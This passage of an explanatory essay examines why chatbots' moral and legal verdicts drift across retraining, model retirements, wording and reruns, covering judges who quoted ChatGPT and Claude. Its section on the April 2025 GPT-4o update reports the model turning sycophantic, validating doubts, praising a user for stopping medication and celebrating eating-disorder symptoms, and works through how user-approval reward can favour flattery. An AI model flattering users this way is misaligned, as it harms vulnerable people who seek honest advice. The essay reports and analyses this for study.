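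In a follow-up experiment, which Astral Codex Ten also describes, some of Betley's co-authors trained a model to use 19th-century bird names. The model then expressed views from that period, including that a woman's proper place is in the home, even though the training data contained no opinions about women.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning taught preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. One copy's documents explained these preferences by pro-American values, and that copy then favoured pro-American positions on policy questions. The other copy's documents explained them by affordability, and it came to prefer accessible products in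 areas such as art and fashion.

Li and colleagues did not test whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution did persist. A developer who repeats last year's fine-tuning on a model trained on different documents could therefore get different policy verdicts, even though the examples of how to behave are the same.

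## Withdrawn updates, retired models and closed weights

Retraining has also had unwanted side effects in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

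ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. It also reportedly praised a user for deciding to stop taking medication. Like the Grok replies of July 2025, these anecdotes can't show how much the model had changed, and neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode gives a figure.

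The update matters for moral verdicts because people ask ChatGPT whether they did the right thing, and a sycophantic model's answer will tend to be yes. OpenAI said afterwards that it had not fully recognized how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a question to GPT-4o in ChatGPT could have reached the old version, the new one, the new one with an edited prompt, or the old one again. A researcher who tested ChatGPT every Wednesday, on April 23 and April 30, would probably have found no change.

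### How user feedback tipped the balance

When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it scores the model's replies using several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

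A simplified example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the total reward for a reply is

(1 − w)m + wu

where m is its score on the main signal, u is its score for pleasing the user, and w is the weight on pleasing the user. A user writes that they have stopped taking their medication. A reply that urges them to call their doctor scores m = 0.8 and u = 0.3, and one that congratulates them scores m = 0.5 and u = 0.9. The congratulations earn the higher reward once w is above one third. If one change raises w from 0 to 0.2, the cautious reply still wins, and the same is true of a second change of that size on its own. Together they raise w to 0.4, and the training starts to favour congratulations. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not said how it weighted its signals.

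### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The results of its automated behaviour tests were generally good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, but these tests evidently did not catch the problem.

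OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real traffic, and they seemed to like it. The result was less reassuring than it looked because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and that kind of signal had made the model sycophantic.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

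The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or personality, block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative. Because it had not announced this update in advance, it also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The October 2026 addendum on GPT-6 Luna, which reported lower health scores, is a disclosure of that kind. But a sycophancy test checks whether a model agrees with users too much, so an update that made ChatGPT more opposed to euthanasia, whatever the user thought, could still pass.

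### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had told the company they needed more time to move their work to another model, or that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model again and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the percentage was higher among users who could.

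| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, except in custom GPTs (chatbots that customers set up with their own instructions) on business, enterprise and education plans |
| February 17, 2026 | chatgpt-4o-latest in the API |
| April 3, 2026 | GPT-4o in the remaining custom GPTs |
| October 23, 2026 | The May 2024 snapshot in the API |
| January 14, 2027 (planned) | The August and November 2024 snapshots in the API |

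The April date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the API dates come from the company's lists of retirements.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* explains that chatgpt-4o-latest, which programmers could call through the API, was a chat model separate from the other versions of GPT-4o that stayed there. The dated snapshots are therefore not an exact record of what ChatGPT's users talked to. Since April 2026, people outside OpenAI have had no ordinary way to query the chat version. The sycophantic update became unavailable within about five days of its release.

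OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It announced the January 2027 shutdown on October 14, only three months ahead, and cited no such concern in its list. A user complained in an October 30 thread on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

### Verdicts that nobody can ask for again

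After a company retires a closed model, anyone can still read the model's published verdicts, but outsiders can no longer test it with new questions. The trolley experiments with OpenAI's models show how quickly outsiders can lose this access.

| Model | Trolley experiment | End of API access |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Original, 2024 | October 27, 2025 |
| o3-mini | Replication, March 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
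| o3 | Replication, March 2026 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Replication, March 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | Both | January 14, 2027 |

OpenAI shut down o1-mini just over four months before Himmelreich tried to replicate its result with o3-mini. OpenAI had recommended o4-mini as the replacement, but results from neither model could show how o1-mini would have answered. The wording of the footbridge question greatly changed how often o3-mini answered yes. Nobody can now test whether the same was true of o1-mini, and the original counts of its yes answers, no answers and refusals cover only one wording.

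The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o is available for a few more weeks. In that time, researchers could ask it the trolley question thousands of times, on different days, and record the system fingerprint with each reply. This might show whether its answers still vary as much as they did between March 5 and March 14, although it wouldn't recreate the serving layer used on either day.

Older results are even harder to reproduce. OpenAI has retired all four snapshots that Chen and colleagues compared in 2023. It shut down both versions of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and the June version in October 2026. That month, someone on the developer forum was looking for archived output from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

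Researchers can reclassify saved replies, for example to separate refusals from "no" answers, but doing so can depend on a retired model. Cen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score how strongly replies favoured each presidential candidate, and others won't be able to repeat that scoring with the same model after January 14, 2027. They could score all the old replies with a new model, but the change of model might itself affect the scores.

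### The Codex shutdown in 2023

Researchers met this problem before many of them were studying moral verdicts. On Monday, March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end access to Codex, its model for writing computer programs, that Thursday. According to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a search found 96 papers with "Codex" in their abstracts, which was probably an undercount.

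After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, but it decided who qualified and offered access only for a limited time. Its list of retirements includes a second shutdown date for the main Codex model, January 4, 2024, which may be when that access ended.

AI Snake Oil pointed out that a failed replication on a newer model is ambiguous, because the original paper may have been wrong or the models may differ. Himmelreich could partly avoid this problem because GPT-4o, one of the two original models, was still available. If the original study had tested only the other model, o1-mini, which was no longer available, he would have had no original model to compare with newer ones.

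Notice periods have improved since then. In early 2023, OpenAI planned to maintain a snapshot for only three months, but the March 2023 version of GPT-4 stayed available for three years. That gives researchers more time to replicate results before a model is shut down.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model. Specialized variants such as chat models get at least three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI advises developers to send the same requests to the old and new models before switching. A monitoring group could do the same with its moral questions, and so at least measure the difference before the old model is retired.

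After OpenAI shuts down a model, it may in some cases let a developer arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team. This could keep the model running for a large customer, but a researcher who wants to rerun a small set of moral questions can't count on it. Retraining experiments are also at risk, because models fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform shut down together with the model they were built on, and existing customers can't start new fine-tuning there from January 6, 2027.

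In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that it uses heavily but only internally. Anthropic says one drawback of retiring models is that it restricts research on them, and that keeping the weights could allow it to make old models available again.

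Anthropic doesn't promise that outsiders will be able to use its retired models because, it says, the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in line with their number. It also interviews each model before retirement about its development and use and keeps the transcript, but a researcher with a new question about euthanasia would need the model itself.

Claude Opus 3 is a notable exception. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available on its website to all paying users and offered API access on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to grant these requests liberally, but it doesn't commit to doing the same for every model. Outsiders can still try to check Opus 3's unusual scores in Phan and colleagues' political tests.

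thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the commitment as more than he had seen from other AI companies, but thought that much remained to be done, especially on practical access to old models. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the commitment itself. In *On model weight preservation*, he argues that if a model turned out to be severely dangerous, for example because it could help build biological weapons, keeping its weights might be reckless, since someone could steal them or the model could copy itself out. That is a good reason for exceptions. It has much less force for a model like GPT-4o, since far more capable ones are now on public sale.

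### Twelve open-weight models

Open weights solve the problem of access, but they don't make verdicts more stable between releases. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four open-weight model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They asked each of the 12 models 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, with each question worded three ways, for a total of 36,000 answers.

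For each line and benchmark, they averaged the score over the three wordings and measured how far it moved from one generation to the next. The average change, ignoring direction, was 8.0 percentage points. To estimate how much of this could be noise, they simulated the whole audit 5,000 times, assuming that a line's true score did not change between generations. The average change in the simulations was 2.2 points, and it was below 3.3 points in 99.9% of them.

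| Benchmark | The model's task | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Answer questions about people in a short scene without relying on stereotypes | 14.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Pick the true answer to a factual question | 8.15 |
| XSTest | Label a request as harmful or harmless | 6.47 |
| ToxiGen | Label a statement as toxic or not | 6.36 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Say which of two sentences, one more stereotypical, is likelier | 4.48 |

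The audit is only indirect evidence about moral verdicts, because none of its five benchmarks contains moral dilemmas or contested policies. ToxiGen and XSTest come closest, since the model has to judge whether a text is harmful. BBQ concerns fairness, but its questions have correct answers, and when the scene doesn't give enough information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. TruthfulQA is about facts. In CrowS-Pairs, the model picks the more likely sentence, so it can choose the stereotypical one without approving of it.

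It also counts improvement as drift. The largest change was a 34-point rise on BBQ between the second and third Gemma models, which presumably means that the newer one relied less on stereotypes. But 19 of the 40 changes were declines, so newer models were not reliably better. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in a score, so the models may have changed more of their answers than the scores reflect.

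Drift ranged from 3.7 points in the Mistral line to 11.4 in the Qwen line. The larger size of some newer models explains little of it. In the five cases where a new generation kept the same size as the last, the average change was still 7.7 points.

The wording of the question mattered more. When Fan and colleagues asked models whether an XSTest request was toxic, yes or no, the score changed by an average of 15.2 points between generations. When they told the models to act as a content safety classifier and answer "SAFE or UNSAFE", it changed by only 0.8 points. Someone who used only the second wording would have concluded that the models' judgments of harm had hardly changed.

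The estimate of noise is rough. The simulation ignored that every model answered the same 200 questions, which probably made the estimate too high, and that answers to the three wordings are related, which probably made it too low. Fan and colleagues couldn't tell which effect was larger because they had kept only the totals, not the individual answers.

Anyone can still answer the question by downloading the 12 models and repeating the audit, which takes about a day on a single data-centre graphics processor. This would not be possible if the models were closed and had since been retired. The researchers recorded an exact revision code for each model so that others can find the same files, and they changed their program to save every answer in future runs.

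They recommend attaching the model's revision code and the test date to every published score and repeating the tests for each new release. The same labels would help others check moral verdicts. Without them, "Qwen approves of pulling the lever" is a claim about three or more different models.

### What to save with the weights

Repeating an experiment on a model requires working software as well as the model's weights. Fan and colleagues had planned to include two more model lines, InternLM and ChatGLM, but dropped both because their first generations no longer worked properly with current software in the low-precision format the audit used. One of the InternLM models produced garbled output. The weights were still available, but the program needed to run them was out of date.

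| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact weights and their numerical precision | Fan and colleagues stored each weight in only 4 bits to save memory, and a full-precision copy may answer differently |
| The tokenizer and chat template | These split the text into tokens and mark who is speaking, and they changed in four of the audit's eight steps between generations |
| The system prompt and the full wording of each question | A model can reverse its verdict when the wording changes |
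| Temperature, reasoning setting and length limit | A short limit can cut off a reply before the verdict |
| Software versions and hardware | Newer software may run an old model incorrectly or not at all |
| Any web pages the model read | A later search will return different ones |
| Every raw reply and the scoring instructions | Others can then reclassify refusals or correct the statistics |

Researchers should keep the prompts they use in their own files. OpenAI used to let developers store reusable prompts on its platform, but it scheduled that service to shut down on November 30, 2026, along with its tools for running tests. A researcher who had recorded only the name of a stored prompt would lose its wording, in addition to losing access to the retired model.

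Outsiders can record their own prompts, settings and replies from a closed model, but not its weights, software or any hidden instructions. Anthropic has committed to preserving weights, but even it might have trouble reproducing an old answer in ten years if it didn't also keep the software and instructions that ran with them.

### Why the same file can give different text

Two runs may not produce identical text even with everything on the list. Saving the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, can make the random choice of words repeatable, and setting the temperature to zero removes that random choice. But small differences in arithmetic can still change the text.

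Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Real processors keep more digits, but a model performs billions of such operations for every token. The order can depend on the type of processor, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely as the next word, a tiny difference can decide between them. In a longer reply, one different word near the beginning can change everything after it, because the model chooses each word based on the earlier ones. This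 may partly explain why Cen and colleagues got varying replies at temperature zero.

A rerun should therefore try to reproduce how often a model gives each verdict. Suppose a paper reports that an open-weight model approved of pulling the lever in 70 of 100 runs, and a rerun years later gets 64. That difference could easily be chance. If the rerun gets 40, chance is very unlikely to explain it, and the researcher can change the software, the precision and the prompt one at a time to find the cause. Researchers can't do this with o1-mini, because requests to it return an error message.

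## Judges who asked chatbots what legal words mean

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, quoted chatbots' answers in two published opinions in 2024. He named three model versions in the second opinion but none in the first, and the companies have since withdrawn all three from the products he used.

Judges often have to decide whether a word in a statute or contract covers something that its drafters didn't mention, such as whether a park's ban on vehicles applies to ambulances. Under the ordinary-meaning rule, a judge reads the word as ordinary speakers would, unless there are clear signs of a technical sense. The judge uses the meaning the word had when the text was new, so a word in a 2017 insurance policy keeps its 2017 meaning. Judges usually rely on their own feel for the language and on dictionaries, and occasionally on surveys or searches of large collections of text. Newsom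 proposed adding language models to these tools.

### *Snell*: is a trampoline landscaping?

The Eleventh Circuit decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* on May 28, 2024. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. When he was sued over a child's injury, he sought coverage from his insurer, whose policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define it. The court ruled against him because he had said in his insurance application, which Alabama law treats as part of the policy, that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. The ruling therefore didn't depend on the meaning of "landscaping."

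Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping". He found no clear test in the dictionaries. Requiring plants would exclude walkways, and requiring a decorative purpose would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that installing it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't explain why and distrusted the feeling.

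One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its definition covered changes to land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths, fences and water features. ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. Google's chatbot Bard replied that this depended on the definition and that there was no right or wrong answer.

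Newsom took the answers as a sign that Snell's work "just might be landscaping". ChatGPT's reply supports that reading, but Bard's supports it less because it gave no verdict. Newsom printed only one reply per question from each chatbot, so readers can't tell how often either would have answered differently. He also came to think the second question was the wrong one to ask, because models are more useful for describing how people use a word than for applying it to a particular case.

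### *Deleon*: thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

The Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided *United States v. Deleon* in September of that year. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. He never touched the cashier, who stayed behind the counter (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). US sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" a victim. The court upheld Deleon's longer sentence because two of its earlier decisions required it. Judge Newsom agreed that they did, but thought both were wrong.

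He knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, which gave a definition based on physical force or some kind of device. Claude's answer was similar. When he asked Claude the same question again, the answer was shorter and had fewer examples. This worried him, because a printed dictionary doesn't change its definitions from one moment to the next.

On August 9, 2024, Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, in a new chat every time. He printed all 30 answers in an appendix. The answers differ in length and examples, but he found that they share a common core, which is that physical restraint requires tangible force, through either bodily contact or an object.

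He gives two reasons for tolerating the variation. First, the randomness in chatbots' answers is deliberate, since most users want some variety. Second, if he could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase means, their answers would differ in wording but share a core, which he takes to be the ordinary meaning. A little variation in a model's wording therefore makes it more like the public.

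One weakness of the analogy is that survey answers differ because the speakers differ, whereas Claude's ten answers differ because software sampled the same model ten times. A developer could make those answers more uniform by lowering the sampling temperature, even if the way people talk stayed the same. Researchers would have to measure whether a model's answers vary the way people's do.

Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint, and the other six don't. The difference didn't matter to Deleon, but it could matter in other cases. Judge Rosenbaum's separate opinion in Deleon's case cites one robbery in which the robbers blocked a victim's path and another in which the robber blocked the doors of a bank. A judge who asked Claude only once in a case like these might have received a definition that didn't mention the decisive fact.

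Newsom never asked whether pointing a gun at someone counts as physical restraint, and none of the 30 answers mentions guns or threats. He answered that question himself from the definitions, as he would have with a dictionary. The 30 definitions are similar, but they are not verdicts on Deleon's conduct.

Ten runs per model can also miss a rare answer. If a model gave a substantially different definition 5% of the time, there would be about a 60% chance of not seeing it in ten runs. All 30 answers date from the same day, so they give some idea of run-to-run noise but can't show verdict drift.

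### *Ross*: a dog in a hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals considered a question of common knowledge, not the meaning of a word. A lower court had convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car for an hour and twenty minutes on a 98°F (37°C) day. The appeals court reversed the conviction on February 20 because it found too little evidence that the conditions had made the dog suffer. Both the majority and the dissent cited ChatGPT, which LawNext's *Should Courts Use ChatGPT* (2025) called unusual.

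Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, thought everyone knows that this is dangerous for a dog. He asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful and got a firm yes. His three law clerks asked the same question, and each got a slightly different answer that also began with "Yes". Deahl didn't treat ChatGPT as a measure of common knowledge, since it can also name the forty-first element of the periodic table, which most people can't. He argued only that a claim is much more likely to be common knowledge if it is true.

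Deahl's question to ChatGPT mentioned that the windows were down a few inches, but not whether the car was in the shade. The majority thought the car seemed to be in the shade, one of its reasons for doubt, while Deahl saw very little shade in the video. Having three clerks repeat the question could reveal random variation in ChatGPT's answers, but not the effect of leaving out this disputed fact.

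The majority replied by asking ChatGPT about the value of a car from an earlier case, in which the court had held that common sense was not enough to prove that a working 2002 Dodge Intrepid was worth more than $1,000 in 2012. ChatGPT estimated $3,000 to $5,000. Deahl then asked whether it would put the value above $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and it answered that this depended on mileage, condition and other factors. The two answers are compatible, since an estimate can be likely without being certain. But each side's choice of question produced an answer that helped its argument.

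No chatbot's answer decided any of these three cases. Courts in other countries have used chatbots for more tasks. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, list judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who used them to interpret the law, and judges in Argentina, Peru, Mexico, the Netherlands and the UK who used them for other judicial work.

### What a reader could try to repeat

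| Opinion | Model named | Date of the questions | Answers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Snell*, Newsom | ChatGPT and Bard, no version | Not given | One per question from each chatbot |
| *Deleon*, Newsom | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all free versions | August 9, 2024 | Ten from each chatbot in the appendix |
| *Ross*, majority | ChatGPT, no version | Not given | One |
| *Ross*, dissent | ChatGPT, no version | Not given | One in full, the others in part or in paraphrase |

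All four opinions quote their main questions, but *Snell* and *Ross* don't identify the models. *Deleon* does, yet nobody outside the companies can now repeat Newsom's experiment as he ran it. Anthropic and Google retired their two models in the second half of 2025, and the GPT-4o snapshots still in OpenAI's API are not the chat version he used.

Newsom's appendix lets anyone count how many of the 30 answers mention blocked paths, or compare them with a newer model's answers. For *Ross*, readers have only Deahl's description of what the clerks' three answers had in common.

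### The same legal question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how much models' answers varied from run to run on much harder questions. They took 500 federal appeals cases in which the judges split two to one. OpenAI's o1 wrote a five-paragraph summary of each case, giving the facts and the best arguments for both sides, and changed the names to make the tested models less likely to recognize the case. The researchers then asked each model which party should win, 20 times per question, at temperature zero.

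A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers included at least one for each party. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The researchers also ran o1 on 50 of the questions, although its temperature can't be set to zero. o1 was unstable on 28% of them, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

This definition treats a split of 19 to 1 the same as a split of 10 to 10. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions were close to unanimous, so a judge who asked once would usually have got the model's most common answer. But on a question that splits 14 to 6, the judge would get the less common answer 30% of the time. All 500 cases had divided real judges, so rates of instability would probably be lower for routine questions.

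A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers in each pair gave different weight to the same arguments. Looking for a common core, as Newsom did with definitions, wouldn't help, because two answers could share the facts, the law and most of the reasoning and still reach different conclusions about who should win.

A difficult case doesn't reliably predict an unstable answer either. Only 24 questions got unstable answers from all three models, compared with about 12 expected if the models' instability had been unrelated. A judge who saw Gemini change its answer would therefore have learned little about whether Claude would change its answer too.

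Newsom recommends asking several models, but agreement between them is hard to interpret. In this experiment, pairs of models agreed with each other 70–79% of the time, while each agreed with the court only 46–54% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may agree with each other because they were trained similarly, or because o1's summaries made one side look stronger than it had in court.

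The paper reports that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance at matching the court's decision and that Gemini did worse. It calculates margins of error of about 1 point by treating all 10,000 answers from a model as independent. But those answers cover only 500 cases, so the true margins are closer to 4 points, and none of the three models was clearly better or worse than chance.

### Nine ways to ask about insurance

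Changing the wording has a larger effect than repeating the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, a car policy covers accessories while they are in the car, and a minor accident damages a GPS device. More than 1,300 people had already said whether the policyholder was covered.

The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings. Some reversed the order of "yes or no", some asked whether the model agreed that the person was covered, and some asked whether it disagreed that the person was *not* covered. The verdict was the same in all nine wordings for only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model.

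That figure overstates how inconsistent the models were. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that a double negative such as "disagree ... not covered" confuses people too, and nobody tested how consistently people would answer all nine wordings. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 scenarios. Still, when the researchers set aside the four wordings that most often produced a verdict different from the rest, verdicts were unanimous for only 33% of items.

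The verdicts of several of the smaller models hardly varied with the scenario. Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked for a plain yes or no. Any of these three would appear perfectly stable if asked a question repeatedly, but only because it gave every policyholder the same answer.

The study also tests Newsom's analogy with a survey. With the plain yes-or-no wording, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation between scenarios in how many people thought the person was covered. Those of the next best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, accounted for 52%, and most models did far worse. GPT-4's answers therefore contained information about how people read the contracts, but they were not a substitute for asking people. Apart from GPT-4, the researchers chose models with little or no post-training, and all 15 are now old, so current chatbots may do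 better.

According to Purushothama and colleagues, Jonathan Choi wrote 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions and found that the models' answers depended considerably on the phrasing. Waldon and colleagues showed that very small changes to a judge's prompt can reverse a chatbot's reading of a legal phrase. The judge's own view of the case could lead to such a change, perhaps without the judge intending it.

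### The comparison that is missing

These experiments measure how much one model's answers to the same question vary, how much models differ from each other and how wording affects answers, but none put the same legal questions to successive versions of a model. *Caveat Lector* (2024) treats variation within a model and differences between models as separate problems. Disagreement between models is unsurprising because their training data differ, but one would expect a single model to answer identical questions identically.

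The study of insurance contracts comes closest to comparing versions. Purushothama and colleagues tested several models before and after instruction tuning, which is post-training to follow requests. The table shows how many of the 138 policyholders were covered according to each model. The last column gives the minimum number of verdicts that changed. The actual number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

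| Model | Covered, before tuning | Covered, after tuning | Verdicts changed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 138 | 138 | 0 |
| Llama 3B | 127 | 53 | 74 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Llama 70B | 28 | 59 | 31 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 70 | 53 | 17 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 | 92 |

Tuning made the Llama 8B model reject every claim and the Gemma model accept nearly every one. Post-training can change legal verdicts a great deal, and in different directions for different models. But these figures are a poor guide to ordinary updates, because they come from comparing a model that has never learned to answer questions with one that has, while a company usually replaces one trained chatbot with another. The two Llama 70B models also come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3, so tuning may not explain the whole difference between them.

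A researcher could not fill this gap just by putting Newsom's questions to newer models, because his opinions and the answers he printed are public, and later models may have learned from them. A new model that called a trampoline landscaping could be repeating what ChatGPT told Newsom. The 500 questions from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme are better suited, because the names are different and the pair released the full set with their code.

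The ordinary-meaning rule would make drift easier to interpret than it is for most moral questions, because the 2017 meaning of "landscaping" is fixed. If two versions of a model gave different answers about whether Snell's policy covered the trampoline, at least one would be wrong about that meaning, unless the word was already ambiguous in 2017. Newsom wanted developers to let users limit a query to a particular period.

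### The case for asking anyway

The practical argument for chatbots is that they are cheap and available to everyone. Newsom points out in his *Snell* concurrence that his questions cost nothing, while the online *Oxford English Dictionary* requires a subscription. He adds that judges lack the time and money to survey the public. The parties to a case can also use the same tool as the judge.

He also thinks that using chatbots compares well with what judges already do. A judge can look through several dictionaries and quote the definition that supports the result they prefer, and few judges explain how they chose. A judge who publishes the question they asked a chatbot and its answer reveals more. On this view, a model only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, even if it isn't perfectly reliable.

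Above all, a chatbot's answer can lead a judge to question an intuition. Newsom had leaned against Snell after seeing the photographs, and ChatGPT's broad definition gave him a reason to reconsider. A judge who uses a chatbot this way has to assess the reason, which can be a good one even if the chatbot answers differently the next day.

Waldon and colleagues accept something close to this last argument. They think judges should not ask a chatbot directly what a legal text means, but could use one to find arguments they had overlooked. They object to direct questions partly because chatbots are not built to summarize their training data accurately. Purushothama and colleagues add that a chatbot probably draws more on what people have written *about* words, in dictionaries and online discussions, than on how people use them. If so, Newsom's main reason for trusting the models, the huge amount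 of everyday text in their training data, is weaker than he thought.

The comparison with dictionaries also has limits because a judge can choose among a few dozen definitions, but can reword a prompt endlessly and publish only the version that gave the desired answer. Newsom recommends trying different prompts and reporting the range of answers, which would help if judges did it. In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller proposes generating many answers and sorting them into categories to find their common core. Doing this in *Deleon* would have exposed Claude's inconsistency about blocked paths.

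More consistent answers would not satisfy every critic. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) illustrates the problem. It had three human examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 Thai bar exam answers. Where the grading rules didn't settle a point, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models agreed or nearly agreed with the majority. A judge who consulted several of those models would have been reassured by their agreement and might never have noticed the other reading.

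*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Grimmelmann's summary calls the experimental results "brittle and arbitrary", and the paper also argues that the usual justifications for using models don't work for judging. In *The Dead Law Theory*, Catanzaro goes further, arguing that reliability is irrelevant because models manipulate symbols without access to their meaning. If he is right, a model that never changed would be no better. But judges find printed dictionaries useful even though dictionaries don't understand their definitions, so this objection counts more against letting a model decide a case than against consulting one.

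### What courts would have to disclose

Newsom voluntarily published his questions and the answers, and recommends this as a best practice. In *Snell*, he didn't mention the model's version or the date in his advice, and he first recorded both in *Deleon*. The version he recorded, "GPT-4o", only partly identifies the model, because OpenAI released several versions under that name. He also didn't know the temperature, which the free chat products don't display.

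Waldon and colleagues propose a stricter checklist, under which judges should use open models, document the settings, try several models and prompts, check specific claims independently and consult experts. If Deahl had followed it in *Ross*, a reader could rerun the dog question today, with and without shade.

Courts have been at least as concerned with confidentiality. In a separate opinion in *Ross*, Judge Howard warned that a judge who pastes briefs into a chatbot might reveal who is hearing a case or leak part of a decision before its release. He wanted judges and their staff to find out what data a tool collects before using it, and welcomed new products that promise governments better security. The D.C. courts had set up a task force on AI in March 2024.

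If a court buys a secure chatbot that only its own staff can use, its drafts are safer, but the losing party can't put the judge's question to the same system. An open-weight model on the court's own computers would avoid this conflict between confidentiality and disclosure, because the briefs would stay on those computers and the losing party could download the same weights.

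## Whether a changing model can give a citable reading of shared rules

A lawyer can cite the *Deleon* ruling by name and date, and anyone who looks it up will find the same words. Before people could cite a chatbot's answer as a reading of a rule, they would need to be able to identify the cited answer, retrieve it, and check that the chatbot gave it and that it fits the rule. Everyone who looked it up would also need to find the same answer.

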